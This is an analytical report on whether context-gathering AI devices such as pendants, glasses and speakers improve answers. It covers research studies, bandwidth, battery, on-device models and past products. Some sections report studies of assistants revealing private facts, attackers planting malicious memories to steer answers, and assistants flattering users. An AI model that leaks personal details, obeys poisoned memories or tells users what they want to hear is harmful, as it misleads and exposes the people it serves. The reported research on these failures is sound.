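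The other systems in the study often interrupted because a product, a menu or a transit sign had come into view, even if the wearer wasn't interested in it. ProAgent had up to 20.5% fewer false alarms than these systems. Part of the improvement came from a final check on whether the wearer was paying attention to the object. Without this check, the number of messages nearly doubled while F1 hardly changed, so most of the extra messages were of little use.

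In a user study, 85% of the 20 participants said they were satisfied with ProAgent and willing to use it every day. The volunteers who made the recordings were students or researchers with an average age of 24, and they may be more tolerant of such devices than other people.

An assistant with more sensors still needs to ask the user questions. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) discusses Satori, an assistant that guides people through tasks. Satori can give the wrong instruction if the user has completed a step outside the camera's view. It could ask for confirmation before each instruction, but frequent questions interrupt the task.

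### Revealing private facts

An assistant with more context can also reveal more about its user. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to write to her landlord about a late rent payment, and its context includes her recent surgery and a loan she is behind on. The assistant may need to mention the surgery to her doctor or the loan on her bank's website, but her landlord doesn't need to know about either. An assistant that tries to be as helpful as possible might include both to make the letter more persuasive.

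Goel and colleagues tested a model on 729 writing tasks based on invented personal data. Each task included some facts that were suitable to share with the recipient and others that were not. Without memory, the model wrote a helpful message in 33.9% of tasks and revealed at least one unsuitable fact in 2.9%. With the recent history in its prompt, it wrote a helpful message in 94.7% of tasks but revealed at least one unsuitable fact in 69.0%.

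A good answer must be helpful and reveal nothing unsuitable. By this stricter standard, much more context made the assistant slightly worse, with good answers falling from 33.2% of all messages without memory to 29.1% with the history.

The researchers got a better result by restricting what the assistant could see. A second AI check passed on sensitive facts only when the task clearly needed them. For one memory system, the share of tasks with a leak fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, while the share of helpful messages fell only from 74.9% to 70.1%. Messages that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 30.9% to 46.0%, the best result in the study. The assistant still leaked information in almost a third of the tasks, even with a model from 2026.

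CIMemories, another test of this problem, gives a model a detailed invented profile and asks it to write, for example, a loan application or an email to a landlord. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), training a model to be more helpful can make it worse at withholding personal facts, so it may mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. This is a problem for any company that trains its assistant to use personal context eagerly. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of CIMemories' labels are missing, which makes results hard to reproduce.

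An assistant can also give away a fact without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests whether someone who reads a routine answer can tell that the model had a particular fact in memory, such as a pregnancy. In some cases they could do so more often than chance, although the answer never discussed the subject. If an assistant helped a pregnant woman plan a party and suggested only alcohol-free drinks, her guests might guess the reason, and a filter that searches for the word "pregnant" would not catch the leak.

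Stored context also gives attackers a way to influence later answers. Goel and colleagues planted 360 misleading or malicious memories in one system, and the model's answers were unaffected in only 40% of cases. Screening each memory with a second model before storage raised this to 85%. A device that listens all day would pick up speech from visitors and television as well as from its owner, so it would need this kind of screening more than a chatbot does.

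### Telling users what they want to hear

Personal context can also make an assistant too agreeable, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a man has told ChatGPT over several months that he dreams of opening a café and that he has no savings. When he asks whether his business plan is sound, the model might warn him about the rent given his finances, or it might praise the plan because it means so much to him.

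*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* relies mainly on PersistBench, a test that covers both this problem and the use of memories in unrelated conversations. The researchers change only the arrangement of the stored facts, to find out whether a better one stops the model from using facts where they don't belong. If it does, a company could reduce the problem without collecting less data.

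Users may not notice sycophancy as readily as they would a wrong bus time, because a flattering opinion of a business plan feels like a better answer. This matters for Fadell's claim because, if OpenAI judged a new device by how much people liked its replies, context could appear to improve answers that had become less accurate.

### Speed

Fadell said that context also gets people to answers "more quickly". Context saves users the time they would spend explaining things, but the model takes time to process it.

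Liu and colleagues timed twelve people as they wrote a note from a receipt, drafted an email about a printed paper, looked up a book and controlled a lamp. The participants did this with three systems: camera glasses that could only answer questions, a phone-based agent with no camera, and a full system that combined the glasses and the agent. They were 13% to 37% faster with the full system. In pairwise comparisons, however, its advantage was statistically significant only over the glasses without an agent, and only for the email and the lamp.

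The relevant comparison for Fadell's claim is with the phone-based agent, because both systems could act but only the full system had a camera. Participants complained that they had to describe everything to the phone, but the study did not show that this slowed them down. With only 12 participants, it could easily have missed a moderate difference in speed. The camera also caused errors. Only 58% of the notes made with the full system were acceptable, mainly because it misread small print on the receipts.

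Longer prompts take longer to process. In Goel and colleagues' LongMemEval test, adding the history increased the text per question from about 340 tokens to 127,000, and the average run time rose only from 2.0 to 2.8 seconds. In the longest BEAM conversations, the average rose from 4.7 to 8.5 seconds. A user who would otherwise spend ten seconds explaining that he is at home, has an appointment at 3 and has no car would still save time.

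Systems that also process images or take actions are slower. ProAgent took an average of 4.5 seconds to assess a situation. In daily use, half of the responses from Liu and colleagues' system took more than 12.2 seconds. The researchers minded the delay less than they would have on a phone, because they could keep walking or cooking while they waited. That delay would be too long for urgent questions, such as whether a bus is the right one when its doors are closing.

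Memory systems do most of their processing before anyone asks a question. The slowest system in the LongMemEval test took about 25 minutes (1,530 seconds) per question, mostly to store the history. If four tokens make about three words and people speak 150 words a minute, a history of 115,000 tokens equals more than nine hours of continuous talk. Even this system could therefore keep up with a day's speech, storing a morning conversation well before someone asked about it that evening. Video would take much more processing.

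## How a companion device would collect, send and process data

A pendant with a microphone could probably record all day on a small battery and send the sound to an iPhone over Bluetooth. Filming continuously would drain the battery in an hour or two, and a day's video would take more than a day to send over Bluetooth. Fadell's companion device would work for sound and occasional pictures, but not for continuous video. His claim that OpenAI lacks the access to run models on Apple's devices is mostly wrong, because an iPhone app can run a model while the app is on the screen.

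### The route from a voice to an answer

Suppose the customer is wearing a pendant made by OpenAI at 8:40 a.m., when the plumber tells her to keep the hot water off. His words would travel in five steps:

1. The pendant's microphone turns the sound into a stream of numbers.
2. A small program on the pendant checks whether anyone is speaking and discards the silence.
3. The pendant compresses the speech and sends it over Bluetooth to OpenAI's app on her iPhone.
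4. The app forwards it to OpenAI's servers over Wi-Fi or the mobile network.
5. A model on the servers turns the speech into text, and a memory system stores it.

When she asks about the plumber at 7 p.m., her question takes the same route. The servers find his remark, a model writes the answer, and the phone plays it or passes it to the pendant. Fadell described essentially this path to Edwards. A speaker on a kitchen shelf would use the home router instead of the phone.

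### How much data a day produces

At 24 kilobits a second, a typical rate for compressed speech, 16 hours of talk comes to about 173 megabytes. Higher-quality audio takes more data. *Full System Architecture Modeling for Wearable Egocentric Contextual AI* (Lee, Alan and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta's research glasses, puts compressed audio at about 128 kilobits a second.

Sending pictures takes even more data. In *EventHOI*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how far they could shrink a video before a model could no longer recognize what the wearer's hands were doing. The model did nearly as well with one picture a second, at about 350 kilobits a second, as with their best stream. Ordinary smart-glasses video needs 2,000 to 5,000 kilobits a second.

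The last column of the table assumes a Bluetooth link of 500 kilobits a second.

| Stream | Kilobits a second | Data in 16 hours | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed speech | 24 | 173 MB | 46 minutes |
| Better-quality sound | 128 | 922 MB | 4 hours |
| One picture a second | 350 | 2.5 GB | 11 hours |
| Modest video | 1,000 | 7.2 GB | 32 hours |
| Ordinary smart-glasses video | 2,000 | 14.4 GB | 64 hours |

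Location and temperature readings add very little data, but raw motion readings add a lot. The motion sensor in Lee and colleagues' model takes six measurements 800 times a second. At 16 bits each, they add up to 77 kilobits a second, three times as much as speech. It would make sense for the device to process the motion data itself and send only the result, such as that the wearer started walking at 2:05 p.m.

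The rate of 500 kilobits a second is realistic for Bluetooth Low Energy, the power-saving version of Bluetooth that small gadgets use. In *Core Bluetooth throughput issues*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer got 400 to 600 kilobits a second from a sensor device on several iPhones. *Achieved max throughput of NRF5340 with iPhone is 520kbps*, a post on a chip maker's forum, reports about 550. Zhang and colleagues found that the rate between smart glasses and an iPhone can fall to 300.

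The first developer's device reached 1,000 to 1,200 on Android and Windows, and had apparently done so on an iPhone 13 before iOS 16. An Apple engineer replied that iOS does not limit the number of transmissions and suggested a different kind of Bluetooth channel, which the developer could not use. An iPhone may therefore be a slower relay than an Android phone, but no one in the exchange linked this to privacy.

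Even the slowest of these rates is more than enough for speech. If the customer left her phone upstairs, the pendant could store the morning's audio and send it later. Video would need Wi-Fi, which uses much more power. One option is the direct Wi-Fi link that EU rules require Apple to offer.

### What the battery allows

A pendant could plausibly carry a 300 milliamp-hour battery at 3.8 volts, which holds about 1.1 watt-hours. Over 16 hours, that supplies an average of about 70 milliwatts for the microphone, processor, radio and everything else. Glasses can carry a somewhat larger battery. Lee and colleagues allow 10 grams for it, which gives 3 watt-hours, or 200 milliwatts for 15 hours.

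Zhang and colleagues measured the power use of a small hobbyist circuit board with a camera to find out which parts use the most. They used a separate chip for Bluetooth. The table applies their measurements to the pendant's battery.

| Activity | Power in milliwatts | Hours on 1.1 watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 100 | 11 |
| Sending over Bluetooth | 150 | 8 |
| Taking one picture a second | 700 | 1.6 |
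| Taking pictures and sending them over Wi-Fi | 1,100 | 1 |

The board uses more than 70 milliwatts when idle, so a commercial pendant would need a more efficient chip. The differences between the rows are more useful than the totals. Bluetooth added 50 milliwatts while sending 800 kilobits a second, and speech needs only 3% of that data rate. The camera added 600 milliwatts, so running it for 16 hours would take 9.6 watt-hours, about as much as a smartphone battery holds.

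A better camera alone would not solve the power problem. Lee and colleagues simulated glasses that send out the data from all their sensors and found that they used far more than 200 milliwatts. In a version that did more processing itself, the two parts that used the most power accounted for less than 40% of the total, so removing both would make the battery last only about 1.6 times as long.

Heat is another limit. According to Zhang and colleagues, Ray-Ban Meta glasses stop each video clip after three minutes, partly because they overheat.

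### Choosing what to record

A device can save power by turning on its camera only when something seems to be happening. *EventHOI* uses a motion sensor and a camera that detects only changes in brightness, each of which needs less than 10 milliwatts. When they detect the wearer handling an object, the system switches on the color camera. The rest of the time, the system takes one picture every ten seconds.

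Ten people used a prototype for a total of 20 hours. The system took 58% fewer pictures than it would have by taking one every second, and it cut the data from 380 to 130 kilobits a second, while recognition became only 1.2% less accurate. This stream fits even a slow Bluetooth link. But the sensors and the program that monitors them used about 120 milliwatts before the color camera took any pictures, so the system still uses too much power for the pendant.

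*EgoTrigger* (2025) uses sound to decide when to take pictures. This lowered the total power use of a prototype built from a small computer by 17%, from 4.97 to 4.11 watts. The computer used 2.37 watts even when no pictures were taken, so a better trigger could not bring the total below that.

Filters that save battery also require guessing in advance which moments will matter, so each one makes an always-on device more likely to miss moments that nobody thought to record. If the plumber pointed at the cracked valve while the customer stood with her hands in her pockets, *EventHOI* would take a picture only every ten seconds and could easily miss the gesture.

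A written transcript of 16 hours of non-stop talk would take less than a megabyte, compared with 173 megabytes for the speech itself. But in Lee and colleagues' simulation, transcribing speech on the glasses raised total power by 7%, because compressed sound already takes little power to send. Tracking the wearer's hands on the glasses lowered total power by 14%, because the glasses sent less video. A pendant designed for long battery life would therefore probably send the plumber's recorded voice, although keeping the recording on the device and sending only text would be more private.

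A speaker has far fewer of these problems. Taking pictures and sending them over Wi-Fi for 16 hours would use about 18 watt-hours, sixteen times what the pendant's battery holds, but a wall socket can easily supply that. The speaker Constantin describes also has a battery. If it were the size of a phone's, it could run the same camera and radio for about nine hours, or less with a loudspeaker and moving parts. The owner could carry the speaker from room to room and recharge it in the evening. It also has more surface to shed heat and does not rest against anyone's skin.

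### How fast a phone can run a model

Edge computing depends on memory more than on the raw speed of the processor. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, as *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) explains. Apple also says that after the first token, memory bandwidth limits the speed of its own chips. This gives a simple formula:

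**Maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights read for each token**

A model with 3 billion weights, or parameters, stored at 4 bits each occupies 1.5 gigabytes. The iPhone 17 Pro can read up to 75.8 gigabytes a second from memory, according to Notebookcheck. Producing each token requires reading the whole model once, so the phone could produce up to about 50 tokens, or 38 words, a second. People speak at two or three words a second, so this is ample for conversation. By the same method, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates about 19 tokens a second for a model with 8 billion parameters.

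Real speeds are lower, partly because of heat. In *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026), Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues had a model with 1.5 billion parameters write the same essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between attempts. An iPhone 16 Pro began at about 40 tokens a second and slowed to 24 as it warmed up. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, running different software, settled at about 10. Both are fast enough for an occasional question, but the researchers rated the iPhone unsuitable for an agent that runs more than 20 times an hour.

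The formula counts only the weights that the processor reads, so a model can be much larger if it uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Apple's most powerful on-device model has 20 billion parameters in the phone's storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion for a given request. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models with a similar design, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI said that the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, could run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, and that the larger, gpt-oss-120b, needed a data-center processor with 80 gigabytes.

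The newest iPhones have 12 gigabytes of memory, but that is no longer a firm limit on model size. In *Millie 2*, Krause (2026) ran a 177-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 18 Pro. The compressed model takes up 56 gigabytes of storage. It uses about 6.7 billion parameters for each token, and the software predicts which ones it will need so that it can load them in time. The model wrote 14 tokens a second at first and averaged about 9 over long answers. An agent using it on the phone completed 45 of 70 website tasks, compared with 43 for the uncompressed model on a server.

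*Millie 2* shows that a phone can run more than a weak model. The main limit now is energy. In one hour of continuous writing, a more heavily compressed version of Krause's model drained the phone's battery from 75% to 40%. At that rate, twenty 150-word answers would use about 5% of a charge, and a proactive assistant that ran continuously would drain a full battery in under three hours.

Long context also takes time to process. With almost a million tokens already loaded, the iPhone needed four and a half minutes to process another 16,384, which is about 80 minutes of talk. The phone could therefore process a conversation as it happened. But if it started processing the morning's recordings only when the customer asked about the plumber, she would have a long wait.

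Small models remain useful for simpler work. Apple recommends its on-device models for tasks such as summarizing, picking out names and dates, and understanding an image, and recommends servers for harder reasoning and longer context. A small Llama model also did well in the earlier experiments on deciding when a person needs help. An assistant could run a small model often and call a large one only when needed. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, describes dividing work this way among glasses, phone and cloud to balance speed, privacy and battery life.

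### What Apple allows apps to run

Fadell said that OpenAI wants to move processing to the edge but that "they don't get access to all that". However, an iPhone app can run a language model on the phone, either by sending requests to Apple's own model or by including its own. Apple's *Foundation Models* documentation explains how to run an open-source model inside an app. In iOS 27, Apple lets developers use any language model, on the phone or on a server, through the same tools. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran their models on ordinary iPhones, as did Krause.

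OpenAI therefore wouldn't have to persuade Apple to let ChatGPT run a small model, as Edwards suggested it might. It would face some practical limits:

- **Context:** Apple's on-device model can handle 4,096 tokens at once, including its answer, according to *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, another thread on Apple's forum. That is about 20 minutes of talk. Other software would have to find the plumber's visit first and give the model only that part. A model that OpenAI supplied could have a longer limit.
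- **Memory:** An app has to share the phone's memory with everything else. When Krause's app tried to hold its whole history there instead of in storage, it worked with 147,500 tokens and shut down at the next size tested, about 155,600.
- **Background access:** An Apple engineer wrote in the same thread that iOS may slow or cancel requests that an app makes to Apple's model in the background. An app's own model stops whenever iOS suspends the app.

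Fadell's claim is partly true. ChatGPT can run a model on an iPhone to answer a question, but OpenAI can't count on the app to analyze sound or pictures all day while the phone is in a pocket.

A pendant would not solve this, because it is a much worse computer than the phone. Tummalapalli and colleagues also tested a low-power AI chip attached to a small computer. It ran the 1.5-billion-parameter model at a steady 6.9 tokens a second on just under 2 watts. The pendant's battery could power it for about 37 minutes, long enough to generate about 11,000 words if the pendant did nothing else. Lee and colleagues likewise consider large language models too big for the memory of wearable devices. If edge computing were OpenAI's main goal, it would do better to move more of the processing to its iPhone app. The companion device could detect speech and discard silence, but the phone or a server would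 have to do the rest of the processing.

### What the device would still need from the iPhone

Meta's camera glasses are a working example of what Fadell describes. Meta gives developers a toolkit for building iPhone apps that receive video, photos and sound from the glasses. According to *Integrate Wearables Device Access Toolkit into your iOS app*, the app asks iOS for permission to use Bluetooth, and for access to the local network if it needs video. If the user refuses network access, the glasses stay connected but can't stream. The developer also has to declare a background mode to keep the Bluetooth connection working when the app is off the screen.

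The glasses' microphones work like those of a Bluetooth headset, so the app needs the usual iOS microphone permission. Meta's *Integration overview* says that the sound arrives at 8 kilohertz, roughly telephone quality. Meta's own app, rather than iOS, asks for camera permission because the camera isn't part of the phone.

This supports what Fadell said in January about skipping the iPhone's permissions. OpenAI could write a single consent request for all the sensors in its pendant, and iOS would require permission only for the connection. The pendant could probably avoid the iOS microphone request too if it sent sound as ordinary data instead of acting as a headset. Apple's rules for apps would still require clear consent to recording, but Apple would no longer control access to each sensor.

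A pendant that sends everything through an iPhone would depend on an app that Apple can refuse or restrict. In August 2026 Meta warned developers that Apple would reject apps built with the toolkit, because the toolkit uses a connection method that falls under Apple's certification program for accessories. Developers could share their apps only with test users. Meta's own app does connect to the glasses, so a device maker can get its app accepted, and OpenAI would be a device maker too.

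Outside the home, the pendant would also need the phone's mobile connection. It could have its own, but the extra radio would drain its very small battery faster.

The pendant would also miss digital context, such as the price the plumber texted, unless the customer read it aloud. Camera glasses might film the message while she looked at it, if the camera was on and the picture was sharp enough. A camera at chest height would more likely film the back of the phone. iOS can pass notifications to an accessory, but for other digital context OpenAI would still depend on connected accounts and on what the user copies into ChatGPT.

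### How much more independent a speaker would be

A speaker with its own Wi-Fi connection would send its data through the home router to OpenAI, so Apple's rules on Bluetooth, background access and recording by apps would not apply to it. The owner might need a phone to enter the Wi-Fi password and change settings, but the speaker would keep working with the phone off. Video at 1 megabit a second would total about 216 gigabytes a month, which many home connections can carry.

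Edge computing also makes more sense on a device with mains power. The 2-watt chip that was impractical for a pendant could run all day in a speaker, and Tummalapalli and colleagues saw no slowdown from heat. It took 72 seconds to write a 500-token reply, which is too slow for conversation, but it could sort through recordings in the background. A more powerful chip, such as the laptop graphics processor that ran the same model at 132 tokens a second on 34 watts, could answer directly, but it would need more cooling and make the speaker more expensive. OpenAI would also control when the model could run, which Apple decides on an iPhone.

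The speaker would lose contact with its owner when she left the house. If she was in the garden at 2:35 p.m. and had to leave for the dentist, OpenAI would still have to send the reminder to her phone. OpenAI would get her email and calendar from connected accounts, as with the pendant.

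## How earlier devices built to gather context fared

People have bought millions of camera glasses and hundreds of millions of smart speakers, but mostly for music, photos, calls and simple commands. They have bought far fewer devices whose main attraction was an AI assistant, and two of the best known, the Humane AI Pin and the Limitless pendant, are no longer on sale. A device can collect context, as Fadell expects OpenAI's to do, but most buyers have needed another reason to own one.

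The table covers eight products. Most of the sales figures come from the companies that sell them.

| Product | Sensors | Needs a phone? | Launch price | Sales | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humane AI Pin | Camera, microphone | No | $699, plus $24 a month | About 10,000 | Shut down in February 2025 |
| Rabbit r1 | Camera, microphone | No | $199 | About 100,000 | New operating system in September 2025 |
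| Friend | Microphone | Yes | $129 | About 3,000 by autumn 2025 | Reached buyers in 2025 |
| Bee | Microphone | Yes | $50, plus $19 a month | Not published | Amazon bought the company in 2025 |
| Limitless | Microphone | Yes | $99 | Not published | Meta bought the company and ended sales in December 2025 |
| Plaud Note | Microphone, vibration sensor | Yes | $159 | More than a million Plaud recorders by 2025 | On sale |
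| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Camera, microphones | Yes | $299 | More than 7 million Meta glasses in 2025 | On sale |
| Amazon Echo | Microphones, and a camera on some models | Only for set-up | $199 | More than 600 million Alexa devices by 2025 | On sale |

Eight products are too few for firm conclusions, and the two best-selling ones belong to or depend on very large companies. Amazon can lose money on a device for years while improving it, which a start-up usually can't. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021, so the Echo's survival is weaker evidence of demand than its sales suggest. Companies also choose which products to include in their totals, and Amazon's includes television sticks and other companies' products with Alexa, its voice assistant.

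### The Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit r1

Two former Apple employees founded Humane and raised $241 million, according to Herrera. Their AI Pin, which went on sale in April 2024, clipped to a shirt and used a small laser to project text onto the wearer's palm. It had its own mobile connection and phone number, so it could work without a phone.

Reviewers found that the Pin was slow, often gave wrong answers, overheated and drained its batteries quickly. Marques Brownlee, one of the most popular technology reviewers on YouTube, called it the worst product he had ever reviewed. The Verge obtained internal figures showing that customers returned more Pins than they bought between May and August 2024. In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, and ten days later the Pins lost access to Humane's servers.

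Today's models would correct many of the Pin's wrong answers. Heat and battery life would still be a problem for a device that small, at least if it used its camera often. But neither a better model nor a better battery would have given the Pin the context on its owner's phone. At launch it couldn't look up calendar appointments, and because it had its own number, existing text conversations stayed on the phone. Before asking "Should I leave now?", an owner would have had to tell it about a dentist appointment. Humane avoided Apple's restrictions by doing without the iPhone, but lost the data the iPhone holds.

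The Rabbit r1 was a handheld gadget with a small screen and a rotating camera. Rabbit promised that the device would operate other companies' services for its owner, who logged in to them through Rabbit's website. At launch it worked with only four services, including Uber and Spotify, and reviewers found it unreliable. Press reports in September 2024 said that about 5,000 of its roughly 100,000 buyers used it each day. The site Android Authority had earlier shown that the r1's interface was an Android app that could run on an ordinary phone. Rabbit disputed that description, but every smartphone already had the sensors that the r1 used.

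AI agents are now much better at the tasks Rabbit originally promised the r1 would do, so a new r1 could probably do most of them. It would still have to compete with phones running the same agent.

Fadell showed the Pin, the r1 and the Limitless pendant on stage in the MIT talk where he said such gadgets met no real need, according to IT之家's *iPod之父”法德尔分析Rabbit R1等初代AI设备为何失败* (2026). He said technology enthusiasts might find them interesting, but ordinary people would think they were cool and irrelevant to their lives. He also said it had taken him years to learn to work with a human assistant and trust one with sensitive matters, such as banking. IT之家 adds that most people have never had an assistant and don't know what to ask one to do.

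Fadell's explanation fits the r1 better than the Pin. The r1 was cheap enough to attract many buyers, and most of them seem to have lost interest. The Pin had so many technical faults that its failure shows little about whether people needed it. Neither is a good test of his theory about OpenAI, because both devices listened only after their owner pressed or touched them. If the plumber's customer had worn a Pin at 8:40 a.m., it would not have recorded what the plumber said about the hot water unless she had thought to start it.

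### Pendants and bracelets that record conversations

Friend, Bee and Limitless are closer to Fadell's companion device. Each is a small wearable with no screen that can listen for hours through a microphone and sends what it picks up to a phone app. Bee and Limitless turned conversations into transcripts, summaries and reminders. Either could have reminded the customer that evening to keep the hot water off, if it had picked up the plumber's words clearly. The context they gathered did improve answers to questions about what someone had said.

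The recordings also introduced errors. A Verge reviewer who wore a Bee found that it mistook television and podcasts for her own conversations. An assistant might then add a fictional character's errands to the user's to-do list. Better models should be able to catch many of these errors by using the rest of the day's conversation. Errors caused by noise and distance are harder to fix, because a model can't recover a remark that the device barely picked up.

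Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann, sold its recording pendant as a companion that would comment on its owner's day, not as a way to get things done. The company spent more than $1 million on advertisements in the New York subway in 2025, and many people defaced them. Two WIRED journalists who tried the pendant found its personality judgmental, a problem that a better memory for the day's events would not have fixed.

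None of the three companies published sales figures that suggest a mass market. Amazon and Meta still bought two of them, which shows that large companies saw value in the technology or the staff but isn't evidence that many customers wanted the product. Meta stopped selling the Limitless pendant when it announced the purchase on 5 December 2025, and promised existing owners at least one more year of support. But CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* includes a Tamagotchi-style AI wearable from Meta among the products that large technology companies were introducing or developing in September 2026.

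Plaud, a maker of voice recorders, offers the best commercial support for Fadell's theory. Its first recorder is a thin card that attaches to the back of a phone. Apple doesn't let iPhone apps record ordinary phone calls, so the card has a sensor that picks up the phone's vibrations while the other person speaks. Plaud's app then sends the recording to an AI service that writes a transcript and a summary. Plaud sold the recorder to people who needed notes of their calls and meetings.

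Plaud kept growing after Apple added call recording to the iPhone in October 2024, so many of its customers probably wanted a convenient recorder for meetings more than a way around Apple's rules. They also choose when to record, which makes Plaud's success better evidence of demand for notes on particular conversations than of demand for a device that listens all day. Even some makers of AI jewelry avoid constant listening. Herrera mentions a necklace from the start-up TAYA that has no "always-on" mode, which makes it easier to wear around other people.

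### Meta's camera glasses

Meta makes its glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian company that owns Ray-Ban. The glasses take photos and videos, play music through speakers beside the ears, make calls, and connect to Meta's AI assistant through a phone. EssilorLuxottica said it sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, compared with about 2 million in 2023 and 2024 combined.

Growth has since slowed. EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported that its wearables revenue rose 20% in the third quarter of 2026 at constant exchange rates. That category also includes Nuance Audio glasses, which have built-in hearing aids, so the figure for AI glasses alone could be higher or lower. Reuters reported in *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, published by KSL, that sales of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses had slowed from earlier in the year. Revenue is also an imperfect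 guide to the number of buyers because Meta has added more expensive models, including a $799 pair with a display.

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses had a camera months before most owners could ask the assistant about what it saw, which helps to separate the camera's appeal from the assistant's. The current line went on sale in October 2023, but most American owners did not get that feature until April 2024, and owners in many other countries waited longer. By April 2024 the glasses had already attracted buyers as sunglasses with a camera and headphones, and reviewers praised them mainly for that. AI may account for more of the later growth, but Meta also improved the battery and the camera and sold the glasses in more styles and countries.

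Liu and colleagues wore such glasses and found that the camera helps with some questions. A wearer can ask what a sign says without taking out a phone. But people who bought the glasses to film their children would have carried the camera anyway, so they didn't need to buy or charge another device to gather context. A pendant from OpenAI would have to offer something as useful as filming on days when nobody asked it a question.

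Meta has sold millions of glasses that rely on other companies' phones. This is evidence that Fadell's companion device could succeed commercially, even though Apple would still partly control it. A newcomer will face harder competition than Meta did in 2023. KSL notes that Google was due to launch its own AI glasses by the end of 2026.

### Amazon's Echo and Alexa+

The Echo is the most relevant earlier device because press reports describe OpenAI's first device as a speaker. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the speaker would learn about its user and their surroundings.

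Amazon introduced the Echo in 2014, long before assistants could make much use of context. Owners have used it mostly for simple requests. The blog post *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026) reports figures for Japan that an Amazon manager gave at a launch event in October 2026. In one year, Japanese customers played more than 520 million hours of music on Echo devices, and Alexa carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions, such as switching on a light. Customers had almost 30 billion interactions with Alexa over three years. If Amazon counts actions and interactions in the same way, smart-home commands make up roughly a quarter of interactions.

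These uses need very little context. A speaker can carry out "turn off the light" more easily if its software has a record of which room it is in, but a recording of the morning's conversations doesn't help. Amazon had hoped that people would also use the speakers in their homes to shop, but they mostly asked for songs and timers. In 2018, The Information reported that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year.

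Alexa+ is a test of whether people want more from a speaker. Amazon began releasing this version of the assistant, which is based on newer AI models, in the United States in 2025. It can hold longer conversations, remember preferences and book restaurants. Amazon (2026) said in October that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using its new Alexa experiences, and that people were talking to Alexa two to three times more.

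The number of users is a poor measure of how many people talk to a speaker. Hively (2026) reports in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* that Prime members can also use Alexa+ in an app or on the web at no extra charge. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that a separate service, Alexa for Shopping, had more than 400 million users in a year. Amazon's count may include some or all of these users.

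The increase in conversation is more informative. Alexa+ runs on many Echo speakers that people already owned, so much of the increase probably came from a better model using the same microphones. This favors OpenAI in one respect, since its models and voice technology are among the best available. But it suggests that a good assistant can make a speaker more popular without collecting new kinds of context. Some of the increase could also come from follow-up questions or from people repeating failed requests.

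Some owners preferred the old assistant. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), a German journalist with several Echo speakers describes turning Alexa+ off after a week. For years he had used Alexa to control lights, set timers, add to a shopping list and play the radio. He writes that it didn't need to be profound, only to work, and suspects many people bought their speakers for the same reasons. In Italy, Moauro's *Alexa+ alla prova* (2026) named speed as the weak point of Alexa+.

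Google had similar trouble. Buyers of its new Home Speaker complained about delayed answers in July 2026, and Google promised a fix (Davies, 2026, *‘I really hope Google puts more effort into things’*). This evidence comes from only a few reviews and complaints, and faster models may solve the problem. But it shows how a more capable assistant can make a speaker worse for its most common uses. People expect a kitchen light to turn on at once, and would notice a three-second delay that they might accept when asking for advice about a boiler.

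#### A speaker with and without a camera

On 28 October 2026 Amazon began selling a speaker much like the one OpenAI is reportedly making. The Echo Studio with Home Camera costs $249.99, $30 more than the ordinary Echo Studio. Kerns (2026) says in *Amazon's new Echo Studio speaker is also a home surveillance camera* that the camera is the only difference between them.

Amazon advertises the camera with almost the same argument Fadell makes. "What's new is context", it writes in its announcement, adding that Alexa is more useful when it is more aware of the room. Amazon's examples are explaining the rules on a board game box that someone holds up, recognizing a box of cereal to reorder it, and letting the owner look into the room while away from home. The owner could do the first two by pointing a phone at the box. The third is an ordinary use of a security camera and doesn't improve Alexa's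 answers.

The price difference is small. Hüber's *Echo Studio mit Home-Kamera und Echo Dot im Test* puts it at €20 in Germany at list price and €10 during the Black Friday sales. This limits what OpenAI can charge for the same sensor. Press estimates for OpenAI's speaker go up to $400, so OpenAI would have to persuade people that its assistant, design or moving parts were worth up to $150 more. The low price doesn't prove that buyers place little value on context, since Amazon may accept a small profit to get more cameras into homes.

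Recognizing objects also has a continuing cost. Hüber notes that it requires Alexa+, which is free for Prime members and will cost other customers in Germany €22.99 a month after an introductory period. Amazon can spread the expense over Prime subscriptions and shopping, and OpenAI could do something similar with paid ChatGPT subscriptions.

Because the two speakers are otherwise the same, their sales will be an unusually good test of whether people want a camera for their assistant. If most buyers chose the cheaper one, that would be evidence that context alone does not sell even a familiar product. But Amazon would have to publish the sales of each, which it rarely does. Amazon released an earlier Alexa camera, the $200 Echo Look, in 2017 to give advice on clothes, and discontinued it in 2020.

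Speakers have one advantage that does not depend on context. At the Japanese event, another Amazon manager, Gianmaria Visconti, said that most AI products are for individuals who have to take out a phone and open an app. A speaker works for everyone at home, including children and older people who find phones difficult. This is a good reason for OpenAI to make a speaker, whatever Apple allows on the iPhone. But sharing a speaker also makes personal context harder to use. If someone in the kitchen asks whether to leave, the assistant has to work out whose dentist's appointment matters.

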